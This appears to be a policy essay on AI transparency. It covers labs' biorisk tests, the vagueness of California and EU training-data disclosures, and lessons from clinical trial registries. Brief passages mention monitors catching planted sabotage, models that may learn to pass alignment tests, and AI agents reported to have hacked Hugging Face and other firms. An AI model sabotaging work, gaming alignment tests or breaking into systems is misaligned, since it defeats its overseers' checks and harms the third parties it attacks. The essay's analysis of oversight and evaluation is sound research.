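Sequitur Research, an outside group, had the model plan and carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work to change the DNA of three harmless organisms, with no help once a run had started. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't yet have a threshold for a concerning result, so no result could have counted as a failure. That admission is honest, since a company could easily have picked a reassuring threshold after seeing the score.

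The last exercise tested whether the model could help invent a new biological threat. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw out dangerous ideas with short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. The experts concluded that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. OpenAI published their overall verdict but withheld the specific findings, saying that publication could draw attention to harmful ideas.

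| Test of GPT-6.2 Astra | Published detail | Limit on outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | About 61%, against 21.6% for experts | Testers used a version with classifiers off |
| Getting past DNA-order checks | 69.8% with biological safeguards removed | OpenAI hasn't released that version |
| Predicting experiments | 21 results from seven academics | The results are private |
| Simulated laboratory work | Three harmless organisms and no human help | OpenAI has no threshold for concern |
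| Inventing biological threats | Two experts' overall verdict | OpenAI withholds the specific findings |

All five tests come with specific information, but the most important question gets the least detail. Readers can learn the model's virology score to within about a percentage point, but they have to take two experts' word that the model isn't good at inventing new diseases.

### Anthropic and Google

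Anthropic uses one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher, with some uncertainty about the second judgement. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but doubts that tests of this kind would give warning before a sudden jump in ability.

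Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against biological misuse. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. This protects the public, but it also prevents a sceptic with an ordinary account from measuring how dangerous the underlying model is. Anthropic's card for version 5.2 does include a capability report from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

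Google DeepMind publishes its test results in separate safety reports and summarises them in model cards. For Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, it estimated how much harm chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios could cause if the model helped an attacker. It based the estimates on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and calls them highly uncertain because there is little historical data. It uses them to decide which scenarios deserve attention first, which is reasonable, but no outsider could show that such an estimate was wrong.

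| Developer and model | Judgement | What an outsider lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | High for biology and chemistry | The experts' findings on new threats |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below the higher biological threshold | Open access to the model without Fable's safeguards |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Estimates of harm in the worst scenarios | Past cases to compare them with |

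Lack of time explains few of the gaps in this table, since all three companies clearly put a lot of work into their tests. The missing items are dangerous to publish or hand out or, in Google's case, don't exist. These are better reasons than most that companies gave to Stanford's index, but the public still has to rely on each company's judgement about its own product.

### Claims too vague to audit

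In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of powerful AI systems are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She also argues that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She therefore thinks the common proposal to have outside auditors verify companies' safety claims gets the order wrong, even though she works at METR, which might be expected to welcome more auditing.

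In its card for version 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) from very low to low. It is hard to think of an event short of disaster that would prove either rating wrong. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe in a given year at 1% and another puts it at 10%. A year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance of happening if the first is right and a 90% chance if the second is right, so one such year barely helps to decide between them.

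A claim about an intermediate step is much easier to test. If a company said that its monitors catch 95 of every 100 acts of sabotage that testers plant, an auditor could check by planting another hundred. Cotra doesn't think the field is ready to build a whole safety case from such claims, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass the test. So Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence first, and publish as much of it as they can.

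She gives three reasons for publishing it. Companies need to know what competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves, and sharing such details privately is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could contribute. Readers could also judge the investigators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

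The first of these reasons complicates the argument from competition. According to Cotra, researchers at AI companies read each other's system cards to learn how others handle alignment training and monitoring, but often find too little detail to be useful. A company might keep its monitoring methods vague to preserve an advantage, even though in this case the public should want its rivals to benefit.

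### Reasons for keeping evidence private

The most persuasive objection to publishing everything is that some findings could be dangerous. If OpenAI's two experts did find a worrying idea for a new pathogen, the system card should leave it out. But it could still report how many hours the experts spent, how many prompts they tried and how they decided that an idea wasn't novel. Those details would help other biologists decide how much to trust the verdict.

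Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason, though even advocates of openness such as Cotra accept that outside investigators will have to redact some intellectual property. Her example is METR's own report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR described its methods in an appendix but published neither its prompts nor its code, so the report would fail the repeatability test that Wan and colleagues applied to AI companies. Cotra thinks a careful reader can still interpret the evidence about as well as she can. If so, a report can be useful without being repeatable, provided it shows the evidence behind each judgement.

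For things that nobody yet knows how to measure, companies could follow OpenAI's example with Sequitur's laboratory simulation. OpenAI described the test and admitted that it had no threshold, which lets other researchers argue about where one should be. The danger is that if a company never sets a threshold, no test result can ever exceed it.

### An image classifier with published error rates

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, along with a model card giving its error rates. Platforms can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but to find new ones they need a model that estimates whether an image shows abuse. Platforms have depended on a few such classifiers whose makers publish almost nothing about how well they work. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency* (Rodriguez, Matias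 and colleagues, 2026) explains why the new card is unusual. Its co-authors include Margaret Mitchell, who led the original proposal for model cards.

As that proposal asked, OpenAI reported results separately by estimated age, race and sex. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that if the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

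The card also describes the trade-off between precision, the share of flagged images that really show abuse, and recall, the share of abuse images that the classifier catches. A platform that lowers the threshold for a flag will catch more abuse but send more innocent pictures to its reviewers. It needs both figures to choose a sensible threshold and decide how many reviewers to hire.

OpenAI may have published the error rates partly because people who use a classifier, like IBM's business customers, want to know how often it fails. Error rates also give a rival little help in building its own classifier.

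Access to data probably mattered more. Possessing these images is a crime in most places, so most organisations couldn't run the test needed to fill in this field. OpenAI overcame this obstacle by working with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit with legal access to the data. The partnership let OpenAI train and test the model on restricted material from past cases.

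Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism, or even liability, as a major obstacle to openness within companies. OpenAI still risked both by publishing a figure like 61.3%, which suggests that this fear doesn't always prevent disclosure. It may have helped that part of the problem lies outside the company, since OpenAI depends on datasets that others provide.

The figures are precise, but hardly anyone can check them, because the law that makes the data scarce also stops ordinary researchers from repeating the test. The tags are also flawed, because American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which is what an image model responds to. Platforms and researchers can still use the card to decide where to look for failures. The few bodies with lawful access to such images could test whether OpenAI's numbers are correct.

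Other developers of these classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products miss fewer images of Black children. A fully suspicious buyer would assume that an undocumented product does worse than 61.3%. A less careful buyer may pass over the product with a documented racial gap and choose one with no documented faults.

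## Training data summaries and safety reports required by law

Two California laws and the EU's AI Act now require AI developers to publish some of the information that researchers compiling the transparency indices had to request. These requirements should eliminate blank answers but may not eliminate vague ones, because all three laws require summaries without specifying how detailed they must be.

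### California's twelve items

AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 and offered to Californians. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code requires the developer to post on its website "a high-level summary of the datasets" behind the system. In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin lists the twelve items the summary must cover and notes that the statute doesn't define "high-level summary". California had issued no official guidance on the phrase when the law took effect.

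OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 260 words long. Anthropic's statement is longer and takes the items one by one. Goodwin quotes parts of it, as does Johnston's critical commentary, *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* In the table, "specific" means the answer settles the question, "general" means it leaves the question open, and "absent" means the statement doesn't address it.

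| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | General: public data, partners, users, trainers | General: public web pages, commercial suppliers, users |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | General: helps systems understand language and the world | General |
| Number of data points | General: "trillions of tokens" | General: "billions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Specific: text, images, audio, audiovisual | Specific: text, images, human preferences, safety data |
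| Copyright, trademarks, patents | General: some data "may be protected" | General: "may include" protected material |
| Bought or licensed | General: access through partners | Specific: some data came through commercial arrangements |
| Personal information | General: "may include" it | General: present "incidentally" |
| Aggregate consumer information | General: "may include" it | General: included if the sources include it |
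| Cleaning and processing | General: "a variety of techniques" | General: tools to "obfuscate sensitive data" |
| Collection period | Specific: about 2018 to the present | General: ongoing, with dates left to system cards |
| Date of first use | Specific: 2021 | Absent |
| Synthetic data | Specific: yes | Specific: yes |

OpenAI gives four specific answers and Anthropic three. Two thirds of the answers are general, and neither company names a single dataset.

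The answers about size are so general that they commit a company to little. Anthropic's answer is "billions," which Johnston estimates is too low by four to six orders of magnitude. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens. But 15 trillion is 15,000 billion, so Anthropic could defend "billions" as literally true. For the collection period, Anthropic refers readers to each model's system card, but Johnston found no such period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7.

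Johnston also gave Claude the text of the statute and asked it to write a statement for an imaginary AI company that wanted to stay as vague as possible. Some phrases were nearly identical to Anthropic's. Johnston thinks Claude wrote the real statement too, based on an AI-text detector. The experiment matters more than the authorship, because an answer that can be written without any information about a company's data is boilerplate.

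Anthropic's statement doesn't mention the pirated books revealed in a lawsuit, or its project to buy and scan books. Rivals already know about both, so competition is a poor reason for leaving them out. Legal risk is a more likely reason, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over its training data, and a frank public statement could help other copyright owners. Some of the other answers may be vague because nobody did the work. Anthropic would have to search its data to say whether it contains aggregate consumer information, but it can write "may include" without searching.

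### Little to lose from a vague answer

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe three fallacies behind such laws: that the required information serves the law's purpose, that someone will make companies supply it accurately, and that supplying it will change what companies do.

A novelist who wants to know if OpenAI trained on her book learns nothing from the statement that some data "may be protected by copyright". She would need to submit the title and get a yes or no answer, which no current law provides for. She can't settle the matter by questioning the model either, because a model can memorise a passage without reproducing it on request. For most of the twelve items in AB 2013, even a specific answer would be hard for an outsider to check without the data itself, so the law contains few verifiable fields to begin with.

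The second problem is enforcement, because AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. A private person could sue under the same law only after losing money because of the missing disclosure, and couldn't collect the penalty. It would take 600,000 violations at the maximum rate to equal Anthropic's book settlement. A court might count violations generously, but a company worried about copyright claims still risks far more by answering frankly than by answering vaguely. Shen and colleagues conclude that breaking the disclosure law may be the rational choice.

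Reformers often hold up American food labels as a model for AI disclosure. When the Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data summaries are even harder to check than food labels, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a carton of juice but can't measure what went into a chatbot from the finished product.

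### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California three days before AB 2013 took effect. Its central claim is that the choice of training data is a trade secret. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the complaint calls datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". AI developers spend heavily on finding good data, and a rival that learned which sources to use could skip much of that search. A published secret can't be made secret again, and California offers nothing in return. xAI therefore argues that the law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

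AB 2013 also covers models built before it passed, which helps this argument. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that courts ask whether the owner of a secret could reasonably have expected to keep it. A company that built a model in 2023 chose its training data before the legislature passed the law, so it had less reason to expect that it would have to describe that data.

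xAI also objects that the law is too vague, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports. If nobody has defined a "high-level summary", a company can't know how much of its secret it has to give up. The third argument is about free speech. Courts are usually lenient towards laws that make businesses state plain, uncontroversial facts. xAI wants them to limit that leniency to rules against deceptive advertising or, failing that, to speech that proposes a sale.

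One reply to xAI is that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their statements without revealing any secrets. Sokhansanj argues that if California accepts those statements, xAI would have to show that the same level of detail would harm it in a way it doesn't harm them. Johnston mentions that xAI has posted its own statement, about as vague as the others.

This reply is strong, but it defends the law by assuming that it requires very little. If the attorney general decided that "trillions of tokens" and "a variety of techniques" weren't enough, the rivals' statements would no longer show that companies can comply safely, and xAI's claim would be viable again. California would find it easier to defend a weak reading of AB 2013 in court than one that required companies to tell the public something new.

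Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026 (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that he ruled only on emergency relief and did not declare the law constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). On 22 July the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argued in its *xAI v. Bonta* brief (2026) that a handful of companies control what the public can learn about these systems. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined another brief for California, the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. In its background page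 on the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, CAIDP expected the appeal court's opinion later in 2026.

Sokhansanj warns that if the Ninth Circuit accepted the free-speech argument, companies could use it against required disclosures in finance, health and environmental protection.

### The EU's form

The AI Act also requires a public summary of training content, but the European Commission wrote the form. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes it as a "common minimal baseline". In its six pages, the developer ticks a size range for each kind of data, lists large public datasets, names its web crawlers and gives the dates they ran. Other fields cover licensed data, user data, synthetic data and the removal of illegal material.

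OpenAI has answered both sets of questions, so comparing its two documents shows how much the template matters. The right-hand column comes from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Question | California statement | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | "Trillions of tokens", counting all kinds of data | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Amount of images | No separate figure | More than 1 billion |
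| Public datasets | None named | Common Crawl |
| Web crawler | None named | GPTBot |
| Commercial licences | Access through partners | "Other", not yes or no |
| Start of collection | About 2018 | About March 2013 |
| Models that made synthetic data | None named | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others |
| Main websites | None named | Categories only |

OpenAI was more specific in the EU than in California wherever the EU form had a checkbox or a field for a name or date. For example, it named Common Crawl in the EU but not in California. Competition can't explain this, because OpenAI's models and competitors were much the same in both cases. Either the different forms or the different penalties could have produced the extra detail.

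OpenAI disclosed little more in the form's prose fields than it had in California. In the field for the most relevant domain names it had crawled, it wrote that they include "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories" and "region-specific portals", but didn't give a single domain name. It may have a defence, since MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of a rule on listing the top 10 percent of domains. Numbered blanks for domain names would have made this answer harder to give.

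The ticked ranges are less precise than they look. OpenAI ticked the highest range, which has no upper limit, for text, images, audio and video. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for choosing broad ranges over the precise figures the group had proposed.

Specific answers also allow comparisons, as IBM's chip hours did, and can raise questions that vaguer answers would not. OpenAI told California that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary gives a crawling period that starts in 2013, two years before the company existed. The earlier date may cover pages that somebody else collected, although the field is for crawlers used by the provider or on its behalf. The 2021 date of first use is also odd, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, unless the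 company meant only the systems that AB 2013 covers.

### Who published, and when

The duty to publish a training data summary began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries and found five documents, one of which Microsoft hadn't labelled as a public summary (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, still reported none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The first versions of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) are dated 29 July and 30 July, four and three days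 before enforcement began.

The same research group, the AI Accountability Lab, runs a public tracker called *GPAI Training Transparency*, which now lists 80 summaries. The form was the same in January as in August, so the prospect of a fine probably did more than the form to get companies to publish.

Blankvoort and colleagues grade a summary by checking up to 242 details. They give each detail full, half or no credit and weight the important ones more heavily. They report one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

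| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Midjourney, image and video models | D | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

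Thirteen of the 64 graded summaries have a B+ or better for transparency. They come from public projects, open collaborations and smaller companies, and none is from a leading American developer. SpeakLeash, an open Polish project, earned a B+ for its Bielik model, so lack of time can't explain why OpenAI and Google got a C+. Large developers do have more to lose from lawsuits and more secrets to protect. Microsoft's Phi-4 document is at the other extreme. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

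The grades partly reflect what data a company used. The graders skip fields that don't apply, so Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, had little to disclose and got a B+ and an A. Graders working from the published document also can't confirm that the listed data is what the developer used.

The tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the researchers found none. Fourteen are Google's, four are IBM's Granite models and two are Writer's, although IBM and Writer led Stanford's transparency index. IBM plainly has the information and is willing to publish it, so its missing summaries are weak evidence of secrecy. It may have overlooked the duty or put the documents somewhere obscure. The AI Act requires publication alongside the model but sets up no central register, so Blankvoort and colleagues had to search websites, repositories and technical reports by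 hand. A related model's summary may also cover some of the 46, since OpenAI's summaries apply to later releases in the same model's lifecycle.

### Enforcement in Europe since August

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. A fine of that size should deter developers from leaving forms blank, but it will deter vague answers only if the Commission treats them as breaches.

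The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the recipients included developers that hadn't published the training data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright. More than thirty companies were asked about copyright, according to Euractiv's report, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that doesn't reply gets a second request and then risks a fine for not replying.

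These requests first target missing forms and missing replies, which are the easiest failures to prove. It would be harder to establish that a list of website categories is too vague, and the company could contest that judgment. The AI Office also has more urgent work. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) describes the office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. Lawyers already dispute how far the AI Act applies in that case.

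### SB 53 and the described redaction

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, deals with catastrophic risk. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and it requires them to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Every report must include fields that take very little effort to fill in, such as the company's website, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all of this in a system card.

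Like AB 2013, the law doesn't specify how detailed these summaries must be. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, depending on the violation's severity. That is 400 times the likely maximum under AB 2013, but a tenth of what IBM says it spent on one small model.

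Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and they face the same penalty if they don't follow it. If a framework promises a certain test before every release, the state can enforce that promise. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to replace the promise with "appropriate testing", which they can do because the company chooses most of the framework's wording.

The law lets a developer redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Sokhansanj calls the permission to redact trade secrets a "safety valve" that makes a claim like xAI's harder to bring.

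If a developer's report contains a method for getting past DNA-order checks, the developer can delete the method but must tell readers that it removed technical details for public safety. Readers then know that the test took place and that something is missing. An investigator could later ask for the original and see whether the deletion actually hid an embarrassing failure rate. AB 2013 has no such rule, so a company protecting a secret writes a vague sentence that looks the same as one from a company that never checked its data.

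The redaction rule has a large gap, however, because it covers only what a developer removes from a document. A company that summarizes a fifty-page test report in two sentences has redacted nothing, so the rule doesn't require it to describe what it left out or to keep the full report. Unless the summary is materially misleading, the company can omit the failure rate without disclosing that one exists.

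## Clinical trial registries: registered studies, vague outcomes and missing results

People can only ask for a missing test result if they know the test took place. This is why medical researchers are asked to announce a clinical trial in a public registry before they enrol the first patient, so that anyone can look for the results.

Registries exist because failed trials tend to disappear. Suppose that twenty teams test a useless drug, and that each has a 5% chance of a favourable result by luck. On average one team gets one. If that team publishes and the other nineteen don't, doctors see one trial in favour of the drug and none against. Registration doesn't make the nineteen publish, but it lets doctors see that twenty trials took place. Bruckner, in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, mentions a largely ineffective drug that cost the public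 billions of euros because several failed trials stayed hidden from regulators. (Till Bruckner founded TranspariMED, which campaigns for the publication of trial results.)

Since July 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, has required researchers to register a new trial before enrolling patients if they want to publish it. Researchers need publications, so they have a strong reason to register, though some still do it late. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* checked 559 published trials and found only four with no registration, but researchers had registered another 92 after the study ended.

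The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to register certain trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website, and submit a summary of the results within a year. A sponsor is the organisation that starts a trial and takes responsibility for it, usually a company, university or hospital. The year starts on the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for the trial's main outcome.

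A regulation in force since January 2017 sets out which trials the law covers and what sponsors must submit. It excludes the earliest safety trials of drugs and small feasibility studies of devices. ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that most of them fall outside the law, for instance because they only observe patients or test a change in behaviour. A sponsor can also postpone its report by certifying that the product is still waiting for approval, which leaves a typed omission, or a blank with a stated reason.

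### The expected-report list

A registry doubles as an expected-report list, a public record of what is due, so that readers can see which reports are missing. Each trial has its own number and a completion date. If a trial covered by the law finished on 30 June 2025, its results were due on 30 June 2026. Researchers who check for overdue results often wait 395 days rather than 365, to give the registry's staff a month to process the submission. They can then work out a figure that nobody can calculate for AI safety tests, which developers don't register in advance:

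share missing = trials past their due date without results ÷ all trials past their due date

If a registered trial has no results two years after it ended, readers know that a report is missing. A "None found" in the AI Agent Index is harder to interpret, because it may mean that no test took place.

Registration also makes it harder for sponsors to pass as having nothing to report, as firms do in Dye's model, because a trial that enrolled patients and reached its completion date has results of some kind. If people treated silence with suspicion, as Grossman described, sponsors would now have to report or let everyone assume the worst. Many neither report nor face that suspicion, which suggests that few of the people who matter to them are checking.

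The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Half of EU clinical trials not complying with guidelines, study finds* reports that just under 30% of the trials marked as completed on the EU's older register had no completion date, so nobody could tell whether their results were late. Some completed trials were still labelled "ongoing" in some countries. A completion date takes seconds to type, but a trial without one can't be counted as overdue, even if its sponsor never reports the results.

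A missing result isn't always illegal. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without results on the registry in October 2020, but US law required results for only four of the trials it checked. The four are probably an undercount, because a federal court had ruled in February 2020 that the requirement also covered trials from 2007 to 2017, and the data didn't yet reflect that ruling. Even so, most of these universities had neglected good practice without breaking the law.

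Results missing from a registry may have appeared in a journal. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials at seven universities, and reports that researchers had put results in the registry for 46% and published articles on 69%. Within five years, 81% had results in some form. But an article is an imperfect substitute for a registry entry, because its authors choose which outcomes to report.

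### Full fields and vague outcomes

Anyone who registers a trial has to name its primary outcome, the main thing it will measure, and almost everyone does. *The Quality of Registration of Clinical Trials* looked at 386 records from 2012 and found only two without a primary outcome. All 87 registry entries in *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* had one, even though researchers had set up those trials in a hurry.

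A completed outcome field can still omit most of the detail. In 2011 Deborah Zarin, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, and colleagues described four levels of detail for an outcome. The first and least specific names only an area, such as "anxiety". The second adds the instrument, such as the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale. The third adds how researchers will use the score, such as the change from the start of treatment to week 12. The fourth completes the description by adding how they will summarise patients' results, such as the share whose score falls by at least half.

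Each missing detail leaves a choice that researchers can make after they have seen the data. Suppose a team registers "anxiety" and then measures it on three scales at three times, with two ways of summarising each. It has eighteen possible primary outcomes. If the drug does nothing and each outcome has an independent 5% chance of looking favourable, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%

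Scores on similar scales tend to rise and fall together, so the real chance would be lower than 60%, but still well above the 5% readers expect. A team that registered the complete answer would have only one try.

Registered outcomes became more specific over time:

| Primary outcome as registered | 2008–09 | 2012 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific measure | 47.1% | 69.1% | Deaths from any cause; quality of life on the SF-36 questionnaire |
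| General area | 36.7% | 21.1% | Quality of life; lung function |
| Vague | 5.4% | 3.2% | Efficacy; symptoms |

The share of outcomes that gave both a specific measure and a meaningful time for measuring it (where one was needed) rose from 38.2% to 57.6%. About four in ten still lacked at least one of these, although nearly every sponsor had filled in the field. Time pressure can't explain much of this, because "quality of life by SF-36" is barely longer than "quality of life", and a team about to enrol patients must know which questionnaire it will use. The cause may be carelessness or a wish to keep options open.

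### Outcomes that change after registration

A specific registered outcome lets an outsider compare the plan with the article. The COMPare project did this for 67 trials published in five leading medical journals between October 2015 and January 2016. All five journals endorsed a reporting guideline, so their editors had already committed to reporting outcomes correctly. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that COMPare found 354 prespecified outcomes missing from the articles and 357 new ones added without disclosure, about five of each per trial.

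Researchers may have a good reason to add an outcome, for example when patients develop an unexpected side effect. They only need to tell readers that they added it. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the researchers planned the test or ran several unplanned ones and reported the one with the best result.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) wrote correction letters to the journals about 58 of the 67 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed the replies from the trials' authors, some of whom thought that an outcome chosen after the trial had begun still counted as specified in advance. Part of the problem, then, was that even researchers publishing in some of the most selective journals in medicine didn't understand the rules.

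COMPare counted every outcome, including minor ones. Studies that count only primary outcomes find less switching, though still a lot. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* covered 389 trials with a clear primary outcome registered in advance, and a third of them (130) changed at least one primary outcome. The most common change, in 66 trials, was that the article failed to report the registered outcome or no longer called it primary. In another 40, the article introduced a new primary outcome.

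Vague registration makes these changes harder to catch. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* compared registry entries with articles for 413 trials. The primary outcomes were consistent in 249 and different in 109, and in the other 55 the registered outcome was too vague to compare. If those 55 teams switched outcomes as often as the rest, about 17 of them did so without leaving any evidence:

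55 × 109 ÷ (249 + 109) ≈ 17

The true number could be higher, because a team that expects to switch outcomes has a reason to register a vague one, but nobody can check this from the registry.

Sponsors can also edit the entry. In the COVID-19 sample, 19 of the 87 entries had a changed primary outcome, and the researchers justified the change in only eight cases. If a registry keeps old versions, readers can find such edits by comparing them, but the published article may omit the changes.

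### How many results are missing

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre published the fullest count for the United States in *The Lancet* in 2020. By September 2019, 4,209 trials had passed the one-year legal deadline for reporting results. Sponsors had met the deadline for 40.9% of them and had submitted results for 63.8% by the time of the count. The median time to submission was 424 days, about two months over the limit. Many sponsors were therefore weeks late rather than refusing to report.

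The newest American figure comes from the FDA (2026), which announced in April 2026 that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be covered by the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. If those trials make up the 29.6%, the FDA looked at roughly 10,000. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the agency didn't disclose which years it had examined. The missing share seems to have fallen by a few points since 2019, but the two counts may cover different periods and kinds of trial.

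In 2018 an Oxford team found results for 49.5% of 7,274 trials whose results were due on Europe's older trial register, according to Endpoints News' *Pharma companies outperform institutions in European clinical trial reporting*. A law in force since 2022 moved new trials to the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS) and required sponsors to post a scientific summary and a plain-language one, generally within a year. In May 2026 Bruckner and colleagues reported on the first 234 trials whose results were due on CTIS. Sponsors had posted results on time for 116 and late for 20, and the other 98 had no substantive results.

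STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results* reports that the same sponsors' registrations contained more than 99% of the expected data. Sponsors give most of this information when they need permission to start a trial. By the time results are due, they have finished the trial and need nothing more from the registry.

Some of the missing European results had been uploaded as documents that were labelled as results but were incomplete. Bruckner's team found 47 that lacked data for at least one primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. Some didn't make clear whether any patients had taken part. *CTIS results in the spotlight*, by Citeline, a firm that sells help with such reports, notes that the system doesn't check the contents of uploads. It also notes that the researchers checked only two of 24 required items, so a stricter count would find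 more gaps.

It is harder to meet ClinicalTrials.gov's requirements with an empty document, because sponsors enter results in tables and staff at the National Library of Medicine review them. TranspariMED notes that American submissions often need several rounds of review before they meet basic standards. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs CTIS, plans to require numbers in a structured format too but hasn't announced a date.

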